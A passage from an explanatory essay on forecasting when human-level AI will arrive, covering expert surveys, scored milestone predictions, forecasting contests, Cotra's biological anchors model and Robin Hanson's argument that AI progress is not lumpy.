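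Both studies also tested the "Maes–Garreau law", a claim that people expect AI to arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, named it in 2007 after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the life expectancy of 55 forecasters, and only 12 predicted a date within five years of their expected death. AI Impacts compared forecasters' ages with how long they expected to wait for AI. If the law were true, a thirty-year-old might predict AI in fifty years and a seventy-year-old in ten, which would produce a strong negative correlation. The actual correlation was practically zero, at −0.017. This rules out the law as Kelly stated it, but many people may still hope to live to see AI.

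Even the cleaned data are not a fair sample of opinion. Muehlhauser found that about 70 percent of the 65 predictions came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. MIRI had created the website that published most of those interviews, so its researchers may have collected the forecasts that were easiest for them to find.

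Surveys avoid some of this bias, and AI Impacts estimates that they give dates roughly a decade later than public statements by similar people. *AI Timeline Surveys* (AI Impacts, 2015) lists several. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI, the median answer was more than fifty years away. Surveys between 2009 and 2013 gave dates between 2035 and 2050 for an even chance of human-level AI, but many respondents were enthusiasts. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) summarizes the largest set of these surveys, in which people from AGI conferences gave over 40 percent of the 170 responses and had the earliest dates.

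### Inferring a date from missed deadlines

Until human-level AI arrives, every forecast whose date has passed is bound to be wrong, so the missed deadlines don't show that it is still far off. In 2029, the list of them would look just as bad if the true date were 2030 as if it were 2230. The years without success are some evidence that it is far off, but Davidson's calculation showed that they lower the yearly chance of success only slightly.

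The failures are also one-sided because forecasts of early AI can be proven wrong sooner. A forecast of AI by 1980 failed when that year passed, but the only thing that could refute a forecast of 2150 today, or of "never" at any time, is the arrival of AI. Skeptics can therefore look more accurate than optimists just because their forecasts are harder to refute.

The record is better evidence about how far to trust any one person's predicted date. If two forecasters' dates are 50 years apart, at least one is off by 25 years or more, and the data contain many such pairs. These disagreements are a reason to widen the range around every forecast, including Hanson's.

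A forecaster might instead try to correct for past errors using ratios, as Kahneman and Tversky did when they suggested comparing projects by percentage overrun. Chess took forty years, four times as long as Simon and Newell expected. Turing's test took about one and a half times as long as he expected. But Claire Cardie's answer to Hanson's question about language implied eighty years, and machines caught up with hired translators in about eleven, a seventh of the time. Applying these ratios to a new forecast of twenty years gives anything from three years to eighty.

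Armstrong and Sotala point out that people are fairly good at predicting work that needs only time and money but bad at predicting work that needs a new idea. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove since the 19th century. They took its age as a hint that a proof was probably not close, but wrote that a forecast of when it would be proved would still need a much wider range than a forecast of routine work. Mathematicians at least knew exactly what they had to prove, whereas people forecasting AI did not know which new ideas were missing.

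## Expert surveys and forecasting contests since 2016

Armstrong and Sotala had used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem whose solution date is hard to predict. In November 2026, a proof found with AI settled it. The hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the experts in a 2025 survey put the chance of AI solving one of these problems by 2040 at 81 percent or more, and another quarter put it at 30 percent or less.

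Simon, Good and other early forecasters expected AI to progress faster than it did. Since about 2022, most of the checkable errors have been underestimates of progress, especially in forecasts of what AI systems would be able to do within a few years. Forecasts of human-level AI can't be checked yet, and it is unclear how much evidence the short-term errors provide about their accuracy.

### Four surveys of AI researchers

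In 2016, Grace and her colleagues wrote to all 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences the year before, and 352 replied. The survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), included Hanson's question about past progress and also asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive. The researchers defined this as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." An earlier survey had asked only about most human professions. Each person gave three pairs of years and probabilities. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and found the year when the average reached 50 percent.

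Grace's team asked a smaller group about "full automation of labor", the point when machines could carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people. The team asked both questions again in 2022 and 2023, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the results. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey of a similar group.

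| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Even chance for all tasks | Even chance for all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2019 | 524, of whom 296 gave usable forecasts | 20% | 2060 | Not asked |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

The 2019 survey used an easier definition, which required machines to do only 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them, but the date was almost the same. The 2016 figure is five years later than the 2056 mentioned earlier because it also includes people who gave the probability for a fixed year instead of the year for a fixed probability. This small change in the form of the question had a large effect in every survey. In 2023, people who named a year gave an average of 17 years, and people who named a probability gave 34.

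The gap between tasks and occupations is larger and harder to defend. Since occupations consist of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 to 104 years later. Hanson blamed careless answers, but the order of the questions may have contributed. Before giving a date for all occupations, people had predicted when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had thought of a job likely to be among the last automated. Grace's team also told only the people answering about tasks to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

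Hanson's median of 2150 falls between the dates for all occupations in the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but is about a century later than the 2023 survey's date for all tasks. He can therefore look like a typical AI researcher or an extreme skeptic, depending on the question.

Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for AI to be able to do all tasks moved by one year. It then moved thirteen years earlier in about fourteen months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two, but respondents from the original two gave much the same answers as the rest, so the change probably reflects a real shift in opinion. Few respondents had firm views to begin with, and in 2023 only 7.6 percent said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people.

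Zhang and colleagues also followed 49 people from the 2016 survey. Their combined date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2062 to 2076 by 2019, although a group this small could have shifted by chance. In the main 2019 sample, by contrast, the dates for 13 of 18 milestones were earlier than in 2016. The date for an AI writing a bestselling novel, for example, moved from 2059 to 2034.

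### Scoring the milestones

The 2016 survey asked about 32 such milestones, from folding laundry to proving theorems. By early 2023, enough of the predicted dates had passed for people to start scoring the forecasts. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, judged that the researchers had predicted six milestones too early and six too late. They had been 90 percent sure of only one milestone that failed to happen, a program that could beat the best people at the video game Angry Birds.

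Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, reached a similar verdict separately. He estimated that the researchers had expected about nine of the milestones by then, and he counted ten. He also calculated a Brier score, which is the average of

(probability given − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.19, which Levermore later corrected to 0.21. If they had expected everything to take one and a half times as long, they would have scored 0.26, and expecting everything correspondingly sooner would have given 0.29. So the survey did better than chance, though not by a wide margin, and had no obvious lean toward optimism or pessimism.

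Much of the scoring depends on who judges whether a milestone has been met. In the discussion below the forum version of *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, Levermore and a commenter named Scott disagreed about whether AI could get high marks for a high school history essay. Levermore said no, citing a teacher who had given two ChatGPT essays 9 out of 20 or less. Levermore accepted that AI had not yet won at StarCraft, because DeepMind's program beat 99.8 percent of players but not the champions. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts argued that language models should not count for a milestone about writing sorting programs, since their training data included such programs. Survey respondents also predicted when a task would be *feasible* for a leading laboratory within a year of trying, while Levermore counted only what someone had publicly done. Beating people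 at Angry Birds, for example, may have been feasible for years without any laboratory making the effort.

Alexander's most striking example is weaker than it looks. He praised the researchers for predicting in 2016 that AI would write high school essays in 2023. But Grace and colleagues' paper, which combines both forms of the question, gives 2026, which would make the forecast three years too late.

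Scoring the survey in 2023 also made it look more accurate than it was, because a forecast for the 2060s could count as a mistake only if a machine had already done the task. The 2016 respondents expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals in 2066. In May 2026, according to The Decoder, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. The 2016 forecast was forty years too late, and the 2022 respondents' forecast of 2037 was eleven years too late.

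The 2022 survey had already done badly by 2023. Alexander found that nine of the survey's milestones had arrived sooner than predicted and none later. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10 percent chance of happening so early. Some had happened before the survey began. For example, a program had beaten top poker players in 2019, but respondents expected this in 2027. They may have been confused to find old achievements on the list, but that doesn't explain their forecasts for the five milestones that ChatGPT reached three months after the survey closed. The median forecasts for those were four, five, five, nine and ten years.

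Alexander suspects that people choose a number of years that sounds right for a problem's difficulty, whatever the current year. If an event happens in 2023, someone who predicted it was "six years" away in both 2016 and 2022 will have been off by one year the first time and five years the second. The data partly fit his explanation, since the typical milestone date moved three years later in the six years between the surveys. In 2016, for example, researchers expected AI to translate as well as a fluent amateur by about 2024, which is close to when machines began beating hired translators in the WMT comparisons. In 2022, when better systems were already available, they said 2027.

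### Contests with money or reputation at stake

Unlike these surveys, forecasting contests reward participants for being right. They often ask about benchmarks, which are standard tests with published scores. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, arranged such a contest in 2021 through the forecasting company Hypermind. The forecasters expected the best score on MATH, a set of high school competition problems, to be about 13 percent in June 2022, but it was 50 percent. They also underestimated progress on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, but overestimated how well systems would recognize images altered to fool them.

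In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 80 superforecasters, who had proven records on shorter-term questions about politics and economics, and 89 experts on AI and other threats to humanity. Participants exchanged arguments in teams and revised their forecasts over four months. Hadshar reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that the median date for "advanced AI" was 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among experts. To qualify, a single system had to pass a two-hour Turing test with a questioner trying to expose it, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems and learn a difficult Atari game.

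Although the tournament encouraged careful thought, its participants contradicted themselves much as the surveyed researchers had. The superforecasters gave a 20.5 percent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of artificial general intelligence by 2050, and about a 75 percent chance that he would by 2100. In a survey after the tournament, they gave a 13 percent chance that AI able to fully replace human labor, or transform the economy as much, would exist by 2070. They also gave a 3.8 percent chance of a year of 15 percent world growth by 2070 but only 3 percent by 2100, though the chance by the later date cannot be lower. Both the superforecasters and the AI experts gave less than a 10 percent chance that an AI would reach the gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025.

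People who followed AI closely did much better in the next contest. According to AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025), 421 people predicted how AI would progress in 2025 between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025. Most had heard of the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or posts, and half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the outcomes. The table shows this comparison and adds Steinhardt's two underestimates.

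| Measure | Forecast for | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | June 2022 | 13% | 50% |
| MMLU | June 2022 | 57% | 68% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts' baseline = 1) | End of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | End of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | End of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | End of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
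| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | End of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly rate of revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | End of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | End of 2025 | 2% | 0.6% |

Of the five benchmark forecasts for 2025, two were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2 to 24 percent and made forecasting easier for people who answered late. The largest miss was revenue. Respondents were unusually optimistic about AI, but they expected only half of what the companies earned. Many assumed revenue would double or triple, as it had before, but it grew almost fivefold.

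### FrontierMath Tier 4 as a worked case

A forecaster who extrapolates a trend still has to decide what shape it will take. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest level of FrontierMath, in July 2025, the best system solved about 5 percent of the problems. Suppose that at the end of 2025 a forecaster wanted to predict the best Tier 4 score for September 2026, fourteen months after the launch, and assumed that it would rise as fast as the score on the original FrontierMath. The original FrontierMath score had risen from 2 to 40.7 percent in the thirteen months after the 2025 survey opened.

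The simplest method is to add percentage points. The original score rose by 38.7 points in thirteen months, a rate of about 42 points in fourteen, which gives a forecast of 47 percent for Tier 4.

But scores usually rise slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near 100 percent. To allow for this, a forecaster can extrapolate the odds of solving a problem, which are *p*/(1 − *p*) for a score of *p*. On the original test, the odds rose 34-fold, from 0.02 to 0.69. At that rate, they would rise about 44-fold in fourteen months. The odds on Tier 4 started at 0.05/0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 44 gives 2.3, which corresponds to a score of 70 percent.

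OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra actually scored 97.6 percent in September 2026, according to QbitAI. The odds had risen more than 700-fold. Epoch had revised the problems since the first score, so the first and last scores are not strictly comparable, but the revision probably doesn't account for most of the difference. Both methods failed because progress was faster on the harder test than it had been on the easier one. Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning that it could no longer be used to tell the best models apart. A forecaster who had predicted 47 percent would have been wrong about AI's mathematics, but this doesn't show how wrong the same forecaster would be about AI that can do a lawyer's or a plumber's job, because every FrontierMath problem has an answer that a computer can check.

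### The expert panel in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a survey in which scientists, economists, industry figures and superforecasters answer new questions every month. Its eighth round ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals on at least 90 percent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system may cost up to five times as much as the human labor.

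The typical expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. If the panel did agree, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. These dates leave out the 20 percent chance of no agreement, so they are earlier than the year in which the experts thought AGI would become more likely than not. An overall chance of 50 percent requires a conditional chance of 62.5 percent (0.5/0.8). That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, which puts the unconditional date around 2057. The panel might also agree only some time after the technology arrives, since people still argue about what present systems can do.

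A shorter-term forecast in the same round was nearly reached before the round closed. Experts predicted that by the end of 2026 an AI would be able to complete, with 80 percent success, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. Superforecasters predicted 3.5 hours. The best figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, but on May 8 the testing organization METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

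The panel's questions have also drawn criticism. In the first round, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked people to predict what share of the panel would choose each as the best match. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), objected that even the slow scenario included a great deal of progress, such as AI that could do about half of all freelance programming jobs of up to eight hours. Making this the lowest option may lead people to see anything slower as extreme. One of the report's authors replied that "best match" also covers progress slower than the slow scenario, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already arrived.

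The post was right about a second problem. Respondents had predicted, on average, that 23 percent of a panel would choose rapid progress, but the institute presented that figure as the probability that rapid progress would happen. Predicting that a candidate will win 55 percent of the vote is likewise different from giving the candidate a 55 percent chance of winning. The institute corrected its wording in December 2025.

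### Swings in the expected date

Forecasters on Metaculus can change their predictions at any time, so the site gives a continuous record of opinion. Alexander followed its question about a modest form of general AI, which would have to pass a college admission test, interpret ambiguous sentences and play video games. The predicted date began at 2055, dropped to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3, and then rose by about 15 years for no clear reason. It fell again around April 2022, when Google described its language model PaLM. PaLM showed that models still improved as expected when companies used more computing power, though it was not a new kind of system. ChatGPT and GPT-4 barely moved the date, although they surprised the public far more than PaLM did.

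At the end of October 2022, Metaculus forecast the modest form for 2028 and a more demanding one for 2040. Grace and colleagues report that its median date for human-level AI was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025. On ordinary yes-or-no questions about AI, Metaculus has clearly outperformed Laplace's rule, though by less than on other subjects. Evidently, a decent record on questions that close within a year or two does not prevent long-range forecasts from shifting by decades.

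The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, revises its dates several times a year. At the end of 2025 it moved them later, when a new model put the full automation of coding about three years later than its previous model had. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, all the authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. Previously, even the author with the earliest date had given it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. In the update, they also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Nextgov/FCW reported that another forecasting group, Sentinel, had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

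The dates in these forecasts are more than twenty years earlier than those the expert panel gave about six months before. Part of the gap comes from different definitions, because a system could replace AI researchers before it matched professionals in every office job. Another part comes from new evidence, since the project relied mainly on an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory. But most of the gap existed before that evidence, and both groups could see the same public test scores.

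### One wrong number in the biological anchors model

Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy tried in 2020 to replace such guesses with a calculation. Her "biological anchors" model estimates how much computation it would take to train an AI as capable as a person, based on biological comparisons such as the computing power of the human brain and all the computation done by animal brains over evolution. She then projected when someone could afford that much computation, given falling prices, rising budgets and better algorithms, which reduce the computation needed for the same result. Her median was 2052, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040.

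In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), Alexander asks why that date now looks too late. He draws on John Crox's review of Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which allowed for AI improving itself and gave 2043. Crox compared the model's assumptions with Epoch AI's measurements. Cotra and Davidson had expected "effective compute", the amount of computation adjusted for better algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. They were close on spending and prices, but they assumed that algorithms would become 1.3 times as efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 3.

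A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that human-level AI needs 10¹² times the effective compute available in 2020. At a constant yearly growth factor *g*, the wait is

years = 12 / log₁₀(*g*)

| Assumption | Growth per year | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's and Davidson's figures | 3.6-fold | 21.6 | About 2042 |
| Only the algorithms corrected | 8.3-fold | 13.1 | About 2033 |
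| All of Epoch's figures | 10.7-fold | 11.7 | About 2032 |

Correcting a single number accounts for nine of the ten years. When Crox put Epoch's figures into the full model, it gave 2030.

Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part. She relied mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months, so efficiency had improved about 1.7-fold a year. She then assumed slower progress for human-level AI, because researchers would find it harder to aim at directly. That adjustment was reasonable, but it went in the wrong direction. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on difficult problems than on easy ones, where people have already used up the best ideas.

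Alexander concludes that the approach was sound but one estimate ruined the result. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* disputes this. Multiplying rough guesses works if each is nearly right. If five guesses are each off by a factor of two in random directions, the result will typically be off by a factor of four to five. But the method fails if one of the guesses has no connection with the real quantity. More than 90 percent of the computation in the evolutionary comparison came from nematode worms, which the essay takes as a sign that the comparison was meaningless. Alexander answers that the extreme comparisons cancel out and that using only the most plausible one would barely change the date. The essay replies that an economist who averaged in the Second Coming and an alien landing would not deserve more trust just because the two canceled out.

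A reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested that Cotra had settled on her date because of social pressure, and that she would have adjusted some other number if the one for algorithms had made the date sound absurdly early. Alexander doubted it, because Cotra had only one real study of algorithms to draw on. The reader replied that her 2022 update had changed about five other things, all making the date earlier, so she could have chosen different values for those. Outsiders cannot determine whether social pressure influenced her. Many forecasters now agree with the corrected model's date of 2030, but it is too early to call the model a success.

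### From test scores to human-level AI

Forecasters who keep underestimating what AI will do next year may also put human-level AI too late, and the surveys give some support for this. The same people made both kinds of forecast, apparently by the same habit of naming a length of time that sounded right, and when they corrected their views after 2022, both kinds moved earlier. The errors also go beyond artificial tests. Forecasters underestimated revenue by half, and revenue depends on what customers will pay for, not on benchmark scores. The theorem forecasts were wrong by decades about work that people had considered among the hardest for machines.

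One can't correct the remaining forecasts just by scaling them, though. The 2022 respondents predicted four to ten years for tasks that ChatGPT did within three months, so they overestimated the wait by a factor of 16 to 40. Dividing their 38 years for high-level machine intelligence by the same factors would have put it in 2023 or 2024. The milestones reached so far are also a biased sample, because forecasts for milestones reached early can be scored first. Respondents to the 2016 survey expected machines to fold laundry as well as the best people by 2021, but machines still could not do so in early 2023.

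The opposite answer is that benchmark scores and human-level AI are only loosely connected. Tests have clear instructions and answers that are easy to grade, and companies train their models to do well on them. Human-level AI arrives only when machines master the last remaining tasks. A forecaster can therefore expect rapid gains on every test and still put human-level AI decades away. Epoch AI names Ege Erdil, whose growth model appeared earlier, as someone who holds this view. Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation in 2019 between the dates researchers predicted for milestones and for human-level AI, which suggests that many researchers treat the two as separate questions.

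How much the forecasting errors since 2022 should change predicted dates probably depends on the kind of work. They are good reason to move dates earlier for mathematics, programming and other work on a screen, because the tests resemble a large part of the job, but they are weaker evidence about robots. The surveys defined human-level AI as AI that can do every task, so even large surprises in mathematics need not move their dates much.

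The most direct check would be to compare the dates for human-level AI given by people who forecast the milestones well with those given by people who forecast them badly. Zhang and colleagues planned to do this as more milestones resolved. Epoch AI made a rough version of the comparison with the 2025 contest. People who expected high-level machine intelligence after 2030 predicted the benchmarks about as well as people who expected it sooner, or very slightly better. But 90 percent of those forecasters expected it by 2040, so although the comparison can help choose between 2029 and 2035, it includes almost nobody who, like Hanson, expected to wait until 2150.

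## Whether innovation comes in many small steps or a few large ones

Hanson's confidence that human-level AI will not arrive early depends on his belief that progress in AI is not very lumpy. *Robin Hanson on the futurist focus on AI* (Bergal 2019) describes lumpy progress as a few big improvements rather than a slow, steady trickle.

### Putting a number on lumpiness

One way to measure lumpiness is to rank a field's advances by size and work out what share of its total progress comes from the largest. Suppose a field has made 100 advances, and the *k*-th largest has size 1/*k*, so the second is half as large as the first and the third is a third as large. The sizes add up to

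1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 5.19

and the largest advance accounts for 1/5.19, or about 19 percent, of the total. If the *k*-th largest has size 1/*k*² instead, the sizes add up to about 1.63 and the largest accounts for 61 percent.

| Size of the *k*-th largest advance | Share of the largest | Share of the top 10 | Share of the other 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 1% | 10% | 90% |
| 1/*k* | 19% | 56% | 44% |
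| 1/*k*² | 61% | 95% | 5% |

Hanson gives no threshold above which a field counts as lumpy. In the 1/*k* field, ten advances produce more than half the progress, but ninety small ones still produce much of it. The wiki page *Lumpiness* similarly asks why Hanson says citations are not lumpy when a handful of papers get so many of them.

The result also depends on how broad a field one measures. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, Hanson writes that lumpy local changes "aggregate into smoother change over wider scopes." If fifty equally important fields each follow the 1/*k*² pattern, the largest advance in each accounts for 61 percent of that field's progress but only 1.2 percent of all progress. This assumes that each advance helps only its own field. An advance that improved all fifty at once would still be a large lump when measured across all of them.

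### Hanson's argument

In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, a March 2018 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson cites a "vast literature" on innovation that he says finds most of the value in many small improvements. He sees the same pattern so far in computer science and AI, so he expects AI to advance without a leap that would put one team far ahead of the rest. He proposes a test based on citations, a standard measure of a paper's influence, which follow much the same distribution in most academic fields. He reasons that if AI research were much lumpier than other research, its citations would be too, but he expects them to follow the usual distribution.

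A single exception would barely change Hanson's mind. He compares AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself to play Go, to one very large earthquake. Seismologists learn little from one such earthquake about how often earthquakes of each size occur. Two such advances in a row would be stronger evidence.

Hanson argued in *How Different AGI Software* (2016) that success at Go is weak evidence about human-level AI. A small team working in secret can greatly improve one product, but a nation's economy combines the work of so many teams that no single innovation changes it much. AI that could do nearly all mental work would have a range of abilities more like a nation's than a product's. He asked anyone who thought AI was different to collect data on software projects to show that it was.

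One reader replied with an example from Arimaa, a board game in which a program had recently beaten the best human players. The program's developer had listed the changes that raised its rating by about 400 points in a year. A couple were worth 80 points each, a few were worth 25 to 35, and many were worth less. Each of the largest changes supplied about 20 percent of the gain, almost the same share as the largest in the 1/*k* example.

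### What citations measure

Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano reported the citation pattern in *Universality of citation distributions* (2008), which covered 14 fields. A paper with 100 citations was about fifty times more common in developmental biology than in aerospace engineering. But when they divided each paper's citations by the average for its field and year, the distributions for the 14 fields nearly coincided. All resembled a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the citation count follows a bell curve. The variance of that bell curve, σ², was about 1.3.

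This is enough to calculate how unequal citations are. In a lognormal distribution, the top fraction *p* of papers receives a share of

Φ(σ − *z*)

where Φ is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a point, and *z* is the point that leaves a fraction *p* to its right. With σ² at 1.3, the top 1 percent of papers get 12 percent of citations, the top 10 percent get 44 percent, and the bottom half get 13 percent. The fitted variance ran from 1.0 in microbiology to 1.8 in anesthesiology, which puts the top 1 percent's share anywhere from 9 to 16 percent.

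No single paper dominates any of these fields. For papers from 1999, the table gives the most-cited paper's share of all citations in its field.

| Field | Papers | Average citations | Citations of top paper | Top paper's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 8,440 | 5.97 | 191 | 0.4% |
| Astronomy and astrophysics | 7,399 | 23.77 | 1,028 | 0.6% |
| Nuclear physics | 3,965 | 10.92 | 434 | 1.0% |
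| Aerospace engineering | 1,070 | 5.65 | 95 | 1.6% |
| Cybernetics (computer science) | 704 | 8.49 | 100 | 1.7% |
| Agricultural economics | 266 | 6.88 | 42 | 2.3% |

Larger fields have smaller top shares mainly because they publish more papers. Cybernetics, the closest to AI of the fourteen fields, had the typical variance of 1.3, but these papers came out long before deep learning came to dominate AI research.

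Hanson told AI Impacts that citation lumpiness seems to be "field independent", which is too strong. Waltman, van Eck and van Raan (2011), in *Universality of citation distributions revisited*, repeated the test on 184 fields. They took the top 10 percent of all papers by rescaled citations and counted how many came from each field. If every field had the same distribution, about 10 percent of each field's papers would qualify. The actual figure ranged from 7 percent in crystallography to 14 percent in the study of paper and wood materials. It was below 9 or above 11 percent in 55 fields, where chance would produce about 13. Leaving out uncited papers reduced the count to 23 of 176 fields, against 14 expected by chance. Most fields are therefore fairly similar, as Hanson says, but some differ by more than chance would explain.

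Hanson acknowledged in a later addition to his post that citations might reflect only the rank of an advance, not its size. Suppose advances follow the 1/*k* pattern in one field and 1/*k*² in another. If researchers in both fields cite the best paper most, the second-best half as often and so on, the citations will look identical, although the largest advance supplies 19 percent of progress in the first field and 61 percent in the second. Hanson thought such a match would be a surprising coincidence. He asked for clear evidence that fields differ in lumpiness and suggested looking at the value of patents.

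The similarity would be less of a coincidence if it came from the way people cite. The review in *Science* that Hanson quoted attributes the pattern to a process in which papers that already have many citations attract more. This process could produce much the same curve in every field, whatever the sizes of the advances. Radicchi and colleagues also mention that votes for candidates in proportional elections follow a similar curve, with a variance of about 1.1. The pattern may therefore have more to do with how attention spreads than with how science advances.

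### Studies of innovation

Hanson names few of the studies in his "vast literature". He told AI Impacts about a series showing the best locomotive available at each date since about 1800, in which the biggest jumps in speed or efficiency were a small part of the total improvement. *The Age of Em* contains a dense list of reasons to doubt a sudden leap, which Muehlhauser (2016) reprints in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. The list cites two economic studies, but for the separate claim that research is not vastly underfunded. A reader complained that the works Hanson cites are weaker than his assertions, and Muehlhauser agreed.

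In 2013, Katja Grace compared several decades of progress in chess and Go programs, physics simulations and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, report her conclusion that progress usually came in small increments and looked fairly smooth when plotted over several years. She also found that better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 percent as much as better hardware. Her findings from computer science directly support Hanson, although she warned that people tend to measure the problems on which progress is fast.

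Evidence from the wider economy also favors Hanson. In *How Destructive is Innovation?*, Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow (2016) used records of private nonfarm US businesses from 1983 to 2013 to estimate where productivity growth came from. They concluded that most of it came from established firms, and more from improving existing products than from inventing new kinds. They inferred this because firms less than five years old employed a modest share of workers, and very large job gains and losses were rarer than they would be if firms grew mainly by taking over each other's markets.

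It is still unclear how to divide the credit between large and small innovations. Thousands of firms may each have improved a product slightly by putting a computer in it. Counting by firm gives thousands of small innovations, but none would have happened without the computer. Hanson points out that big ideas usually need many small complementary ones before they work, which spreads their effects over time. But the small ideas would also be useless without the big one, so no formula can determine how much of the gain belongs to each.

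### Firms, services and the many tools of intelligence

Hanson extended the argument from innovations to tasks in February 2019. In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, he recalls that Marx and Engels expected a monopolist to dominate each industry, and these monopolists to merge into a few firms that ran everything. Many people found this plausible, but it did not happen. He thinks the fear that a few powerful AI systems will take over repeats the mistake.

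Economists explain the size of firms partly by "make versus buy". A firm does better to make something itself if the work needs close coordination with its main decisions or is hard to write a contract for. Otherwise it can usually buy from a specialist, and smaller firms are more efficient. Hanson applies this idea to *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), in which Drexler imagines advanced AI as a large collection of services, such as translating, planning and testing, often supplied by separate companies. In Drexler's proposal, no service would need a scope wide enough to be dangerous.

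The critics Hanson quotes doubted that AI would divide so neatly into separate parts. The AI researcher Rohin Shah wrote that a system trained on a whole task at once usually outperforms one people build from separate components, as had already happened in computer vision and language processing. Another critic expected that combining services would be more efficient if many of them needed similar abilities. Hanson answered that people new to software always underestimate how much structure large systems need.

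Hanson's critics have been closer to right so far. A single language model can now translate, write programs and describe videos, and because training it is so expensive, its developer has a strong incentive to sell it for as many tasks as possible. Hanson was right that competing firms would offer systems of similar ability. But this is weak evidence about the size of innovations, since rivals can all copy the same large advance.

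Hanson's view of AI services follows from his view of intelligence. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson* (2016), he thinks the brain has many modules with different structures, and that a single mental task uses many of them. If 100 modules contribute equally to performance, doubling the contribution of one raises the total by 1 percent. He told AI Impacts that people assume a genius like the mathematician John von Neumann was better in about five ways, when there may have been 100,000.

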